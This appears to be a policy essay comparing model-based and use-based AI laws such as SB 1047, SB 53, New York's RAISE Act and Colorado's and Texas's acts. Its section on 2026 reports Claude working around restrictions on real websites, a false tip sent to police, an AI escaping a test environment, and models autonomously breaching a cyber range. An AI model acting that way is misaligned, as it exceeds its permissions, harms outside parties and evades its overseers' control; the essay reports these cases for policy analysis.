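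Mowshowitz answered that "danger and ability to cause catastrophic events are absolutely model properties". His claim is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They showed that nobody can certify a model as safe in every setting, while his argument requires only the weaker claim that a model without a dangerous ability cannot supply it in any setting. A developer that finds such an ability can delay the release, restrict access or keep the weights private, even if it can never prove the model safe. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, took a similar middle position, holding that some protections work best on the model and others on the system or its setting, and that deciding which takes judgment.

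Both sides favored a test of marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people can already do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted regulators to assess it, and Mowshowitz praised SB 1047 for applying much the same test. He feared that use-based laws would hold every system to an absolute standard instead.

Mowshowitz and Lee disagreed more about how much outside defences can achieve. In *AI #88*, Mowshowitz discussed Lee's proposal to "lock down the physical world" by regulating laboratories that synthesise new viruses and auditing power plants. He favoured much more security of that kind whether or not AI was a concern. But if everybody had access to dangerous models, he expected the lockdown to require surveillance and ever harsher controls, which would restrict freedom far more than rules for a few developers. He thought the lockdown would still fail against a sufficiently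 capable AI.

Email scanners, laboratory rules and misuse reports from the companies that host models would all work outside the model to address large-scale harm, but the Colorado act required none of them. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about models, an impact assessment of hiring software does not protect anybody from a cyberattack.

### What AI systems did in 2026

Much of this dispute was about models that did not yet exist. Three findings from late 2026 give it firmer ground.

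The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the first in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one imitated a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

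The difference between the old model and the new ones is good evidence for Mowshowitz's argument, because it suggests that the danger came from the models' own abilities. But the setting also mattered, since the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In an earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Active defenders might also have stopped some of the attacks in the institute's test.

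The result also weakens the argument from phishing emails, which is that a model writing one email has no information about the rest of the crime. A model that carries out a whole attack has much more of the context, and so does a company that monitors it. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this, and wanted testers to watch for models that could automate a complete attack so that defenders would have early warning.

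When the safeguards are on, an attacker has to get past them first. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep rephrasing, so the remaining 8.5 per cent is a real weakness. OpenAI therefore also sets stricter limits on accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors more of their activity. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended this kind of monitoring because it is easier to judge an account's purpose from its history than from a single request.

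These protections depend on OpenAI running the model on its own computers. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months. If that gap holds, anybody could download a model with Astra's hacking ability in 2027 and remove its safeguards. Alexander was less alarmed than Mowshowitz, because six months gives developers of closed models time to warn people and prepare, if their own models are under control. That warning depends on somebody testing the closed models for dangerous abilities, which neither Colorado's laws nor HB 149 requires.

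The second finding concerns Anthropic, which sells one underlying model as two products. When the arrangement began in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable was for general use and had conservative safeguards, while Mythos, which lacked them in areas such as cybersecurity, went only to selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had decided no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Anthropic kept the arrangement for version 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

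Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument here. The same model poses different risks in the two products, so its safety depends on the safeguards and the customers as well as its abilities. Mowshowitz's statement that developers have "very little control" over the use of a public model is too strong for a model that its developer hosts. Anthropic in effect sets its own use-based rules by deciding who may use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and it can enforce them because it keeps the weights private. If it published the weights, users could remove Fable's safeguards, and the distinction between the products would disappear.

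The third finding concerns harm that occurs before a model's release or inside the company developing it. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that US government agencies run. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) described a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam.

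Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, and these incidents were far from catastrophic. They matter here because no customer had misused anything, and a law covering consequential decisions about someone's job or loan would not have applied. SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions before training a covered model, though a small model such as Haiku might have fallen below its threshold, as Newsom's objection suggests.

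Developers do not always use the control that Mowshowitz says only they have. In a podcast interview summarized in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he discussed an AI that had hacked its way out of a test environment. He was surprised that nobody had told the environment's builder to keep it off the internet, and that nobody had then checked on it for a week while the safeguards were down, but the escape itself did not surprise him.

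OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, before staff can use it internally. Anthropic responded to its own incidents by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Lee or Narayanan and Kapoor might have advised a similar step, since it changed the model's surroundings rather than the model, but only Anthropic could take it.

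## Can rules for frontier developers replace rules on uses?

Supporters of use-based laws worry about harm to individuals. Software already helps decide who gets a job, a flat or medical care, and people who are refused seldom learn how it evaluated them. The Texas Legislature's statement of intent for HB 149 warned of AI systems that may "inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". In SB 26-189, the Colorado General Assembly declared that people should receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions".

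The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wanted more than information. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports its complaint that Colorado's replacement act removes "many important safety and testing requirements". EPIC would have even more reason to complain about Texas, where HB 149 prohibits discrimination only when it is intentional, even though the statement of intent raises concerns about unintentional bias.

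### Evidence of harm, and Ball's reply

The best-known evidence comes from a hospital, where Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that selected patients for extra care (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). They compared the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. When the researchers simulated removing this gap, the Black share of qualifying patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

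The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a hospital that checked only their accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the bias because they could compare patients' scores with their medical records, which no patient could have done.

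The leading hiring case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used its screening tools and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged forty or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

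Ball accepts that some research on algorithmic bias is damning. But he argued in February 2025 that developers catch many problems in testing, and that existing civil-rights and consumer law can deal with the rest. He called the hospital software poorly designed, but did not think it justified an American law like the EU's AI Act. On facial recognition, he cited a *Washington Post* survey of police departments that found eight false arrests, all of which ended with prosecutors dropping the charges. He thought police probably make more such mistakes without the software, though he knew of no study comparing the two.

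Reporters found eight arrests, but there may have been more. Colorado's act did not cover policing, so the arrests are weak evidence about hiring or lending. The Workday case supports Ball more strongly, because applicants could pursue a software vendor under laws that long predate modern AI.

Defenders answer that such laws are hard to use without disclosure. Mobley knew whom to sue because he had applied through Workday's platform, but many applicants never find out what software an employer uses. Under SB 26-189, a rejected applicant can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The applicant then knows whom to sue but still has to prove the case. A disparate-impact claim needs figures on how the software treated whole groups, which one person's explanation will not contain. The impact assessments required by the 2024 act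 might have included some of these figures, at least for the attorney general, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

Colorado's SB 26-189 would also have done little about the hospital software, the best-documented case of algorithmic bias. The law exempts health-care providers covered by federal health-privacy law from nearly all its duties, except when they hire staff or decide who gets financial help. Otherwise, they only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies.

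Rules for frontier developers would not help these people. The hospital software was a narrow predictive model, far too small to count as a frontier model. Wrongly rejecting a million job applicants would not count as a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, or New York's RAISE Act. Both define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

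### Who has to comply with the enacted laws

Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in January 2025 that HB 1709 was much more aggressive than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have applied only to developers of the most expensive models, while HB 1709 put a duty of reasonable care on AI developers of any size, distributors such as cloud companies, and all but small business users. HB 1709 also created a council that could issue binding rules on "ethical" AI, while SB 1047 gave its regulator only narrow rule-making powers.

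Ball was right about who would have had to comply, but neither bill became law in that form. States have since enacted milder laws of both kinds. Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

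| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 26-189 (Colorado) | HB 149 (Texas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Businesses whose software materially influences a consequential decision, and its developers | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas |
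| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours; help pay for the regulator | Notice, explanation of a refusal, correction of data, human review, records | Do not develop or deploy AI with a banned intent |
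| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Generally $20,000 per violation | $200,000 per violation that the business cannot cure |
| Duties on businesses that only use AI | None | None | Nearly all the main duties | The bans; notices mainly from government bodies and health-care providers |

The two frontier laws impose no duties on ordinary users. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the RAISE Act does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. Ball's hiring company, with its seven AI systems, would have no duties under either law. In Texas it would have to avoid intentional discrimination, which federal law already forbids. HB 149, as codified (Texas Legislature, 2025), also overrides city and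 county rules on the use of AI, so the company would not face a local hiring law like New York City's.

Colorado would still require the company to act, but for fewer uses than under the 2024 act. SB 26-189 explicitly excludes advertising and routine scheduling, and it exempts drafting tools. That removes at least the job description, the adverts and the interview scheduling from Ball's list, but leaves filtering applications and setting the salary.

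The fines are less unequal than they look. For any developer big enough to face it, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Colorado's Consumer Protection Act counts each affected consumer as a separate violation, so an employer that failed to notify 500 applicants could in theory owe $10 million, though it would normally get a chance to correct the violation first.

### What the frontier laws do about catastrophic risk

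The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the rewritten RAISE Act, requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it addresses that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessments of the risk from internal use. Colorado's laws and HB 149 contain nothing comparable.

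The protection is still limited because the act does not forbid a developer to release a dangerous model. A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a framework, ignores its own framework, hides an incident or makes misleading statements about the risk. The version that New York legislators passed in June 2025 banned releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done, but the rewrite removed that ban.

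The definitions also leave gaps. The act counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would probably not apply if a criminal group used a chatbot to break into a water company and directed each step itself. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would not have been a reportable incident either, because it injured nobody and was not an attempt to deceive Anthropic in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

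### Whether developers' costs reach their customers

Developers can pass the cost of these laws on to their customers. The price increase should be small, because a developer writes one framework for all its customers, while under a use-based law each business has to do its own work. Suppose compliance cost a developer $5 million a year. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, that is 1 per cent of revenue, so recovering all of it would add about $10 to a $1,000 subscription. A larger developer would need a smaller increase. Developers below the threshold only have to publish a short transparency report, report incidents and avoid making misleading statements.

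Customers may also do some extra work. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the lawyers Peltz and Lawrence (2025) told New York businesses to expect some effect through "vendor diligence and risk management expectations". For example, a bank might read its supplier's framework before signing a contract. The law does not require such checks, and the published framework should make them easier.

Customers could lose more if the rules made models worse or delayed their release. Ball predicted that HB 1709's liability for discrimination would lead developers to censor their models heavily, which every user would notice. SB 1047's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk could have delayed some models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give developers much less reason to censor or delay models, since they create no new liability for the harm a model causes and do not forbid releases.

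Mowshowitz used share prices to test whether SB 1047 would have damaged the AI industry. On 17 September 2024, after Newsom had spoken of the bill's "chilling effect", its chance of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 per cent on the prediction market Polymarket. If investors had expected the bill to do serious damage, AI companies' shares should have risen. He saw no substantial movement that day or on the Monday after the veto. He put most weight on Nvidia, which makes AI chips, because any large fall in AI development would hurt it, whereas Google and Microsoft might gain from some regulation.

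This is good evidence against the most extreme warnings about SB 1047, but a moderate cost would have been too small to detect this way. If the bill would have reduced Nvidia's value by 5 per cent, a fall of 26 percentage points in the bill's chances should have raised the share price by about 1.3 per cent. Nvidia often moved more than that in a day in 2024, and investors were also waiting for a Federal Reserve decision on interest rates the next day. A 20 per cent loss would have meant a rise of about 5 per cent, which is easier to see. Mowshowitz himself noted that storm damage at Spruce Pine, a source of quartz for chipmaking, made the market's reaction to the veto harder to interpret.

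Share prices also don't cover start-ups, universities and private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. And if investors agreed with Mowshowitz that the veto made harsher use-based laws more likely, the good news of the veto and the bad news of those laws could have cancelled out in share prices.

Politics can move these shares. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the November 2026 midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. But an election changes expectations about much more than AI rules, so the sell-off can't be used to estimate how any one law would affect share prices.

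### Where Ball and Mowshowitz disagree

Ball and Mowshowitz agree about use-based laws but disagreed about SB 1047. Mowshowitz supported the bill and described its main requirement as having, publishing and following a safety policy. Ball thought Newsom was wise to veto it because it combined liability, audits, customer checks at data centres, whistleblower protection and a public computing project.

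Ball's deeper objection to regulating models, set out in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, was that an agency created to do so would, over ten or twenty years, end up regulating uses. He imagined this happening to the Frontier Model Division, an agency proposed in an early version of SB 1047. If no catastrophes occur, its staff have little to do and want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start using frontier models to teach their children at home, and the teachers' unions demand action. Politicians turn to the agency because it understands those models. It re-examines the developer's safety paperwork and finds fault, and the state sues. Legislators then reward the agency with more staff and wider powers.

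This could happen only if the agency had spare time and flexible powers. California's legislators removed the Frontier Model Division before they passed SB 1047, and SB 53 sends incident reports to the state's existing emergency services office. New York comes closer to what Ball feared. The RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, charges large developers for its costs, and lets it add reporting requirements. But the office cannot block a model, and the attorney general must go to court to fine a developer that breaks its safety duties. Ball expected special interests to capture the proposed Texas council too, so his argument is no reason to prefer use-based regulators.

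The two writers later moved closer on frontier rules. The day after the veto, Ball suggested in Hyperdimensional that supporters split SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. SB 53 covers whistleblowers and transparency, and by August 2025 Ball credited its drafters with restraint and respect for technical reality. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both contain most of what Mowshowitz had called the core of SB 1047, but neither has the release ban that made SB 1047 stricter.

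### What happened after the veto

Mowshowitz warned opponents of SB 1047 that they would wish they had accepted the bill. He expected California to turn to use-based rules and give deployers a growing list of vague requirements. He also quoted the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who predicted that the next bill would cover all AI models, large and small.

California's SB 53, the main law that followed, was narrower. Amendments gave developers with revenue below $500 million lighter duties and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final maximum is $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Colorado and Texas also moved away from the rules Mowshowitz feared. Virginia's legislature passed a bill like Colorado's, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025.

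What California's agencies did fits the forecast better. In 2025 the state's privacy regulator completed rules that require many businesses to write risk assessments and to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions. The state's Civil Rights Council adopted rules on automated hiring decisions the same year. These are use-based rules, and some are more burdensome than anything in SB 26-189. But both agencies had started work on them before the veto, so the veto probably did not cause them.

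In *AI #123* (July 2025), Mowshowitz repeated that anyone who turned down SB 1047 was "not going to get a better debate later". Less than three months later, developers got a lighter law. He expected the worst debate to come right after a major disaster, and that part of his forecast may still come true.

### Federal preemption

Congress could change all of this through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In 2024 Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein proposed that Congress preempt state regulation of AI models. By February 2025 Ball was also worried about use-based laws, and warned that preemption would become harder once states had passed them, because those states' representatives in Washington would defend the laws.

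Mowshowitz opposed the most sweeping attempt, a moratorium on state AI regulation that the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. He called it "insane", even though it could have stopped the use-based laws he disliked. In the same post he cited the researcher Steven Adler's finding that about 40 per cent of the "1,000+" state AI bills were not really about AI, and that about 90 per cent of the rest imposed no specific requirements on AI developers. This is fair evidence against claims that the states were about to smother frontier development. It does not address Ball's complaint, because by this measure a bill that burdens only deployers would count as harmless.

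The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws on AI in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's 2024 act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported.

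The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A draft they had circulated in June would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

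The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would leave state rules for deployers and users in place, so Ball's hiring company would still have to comply with Colorado's law. Colorado's requirement that developers document known risks is harder to classify, since a court might treat it as risk transparency.

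In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. California and New York could then keep any parts of their frontier laws that are stricter than the federal standard, but someone would have to decide which parts qualify.
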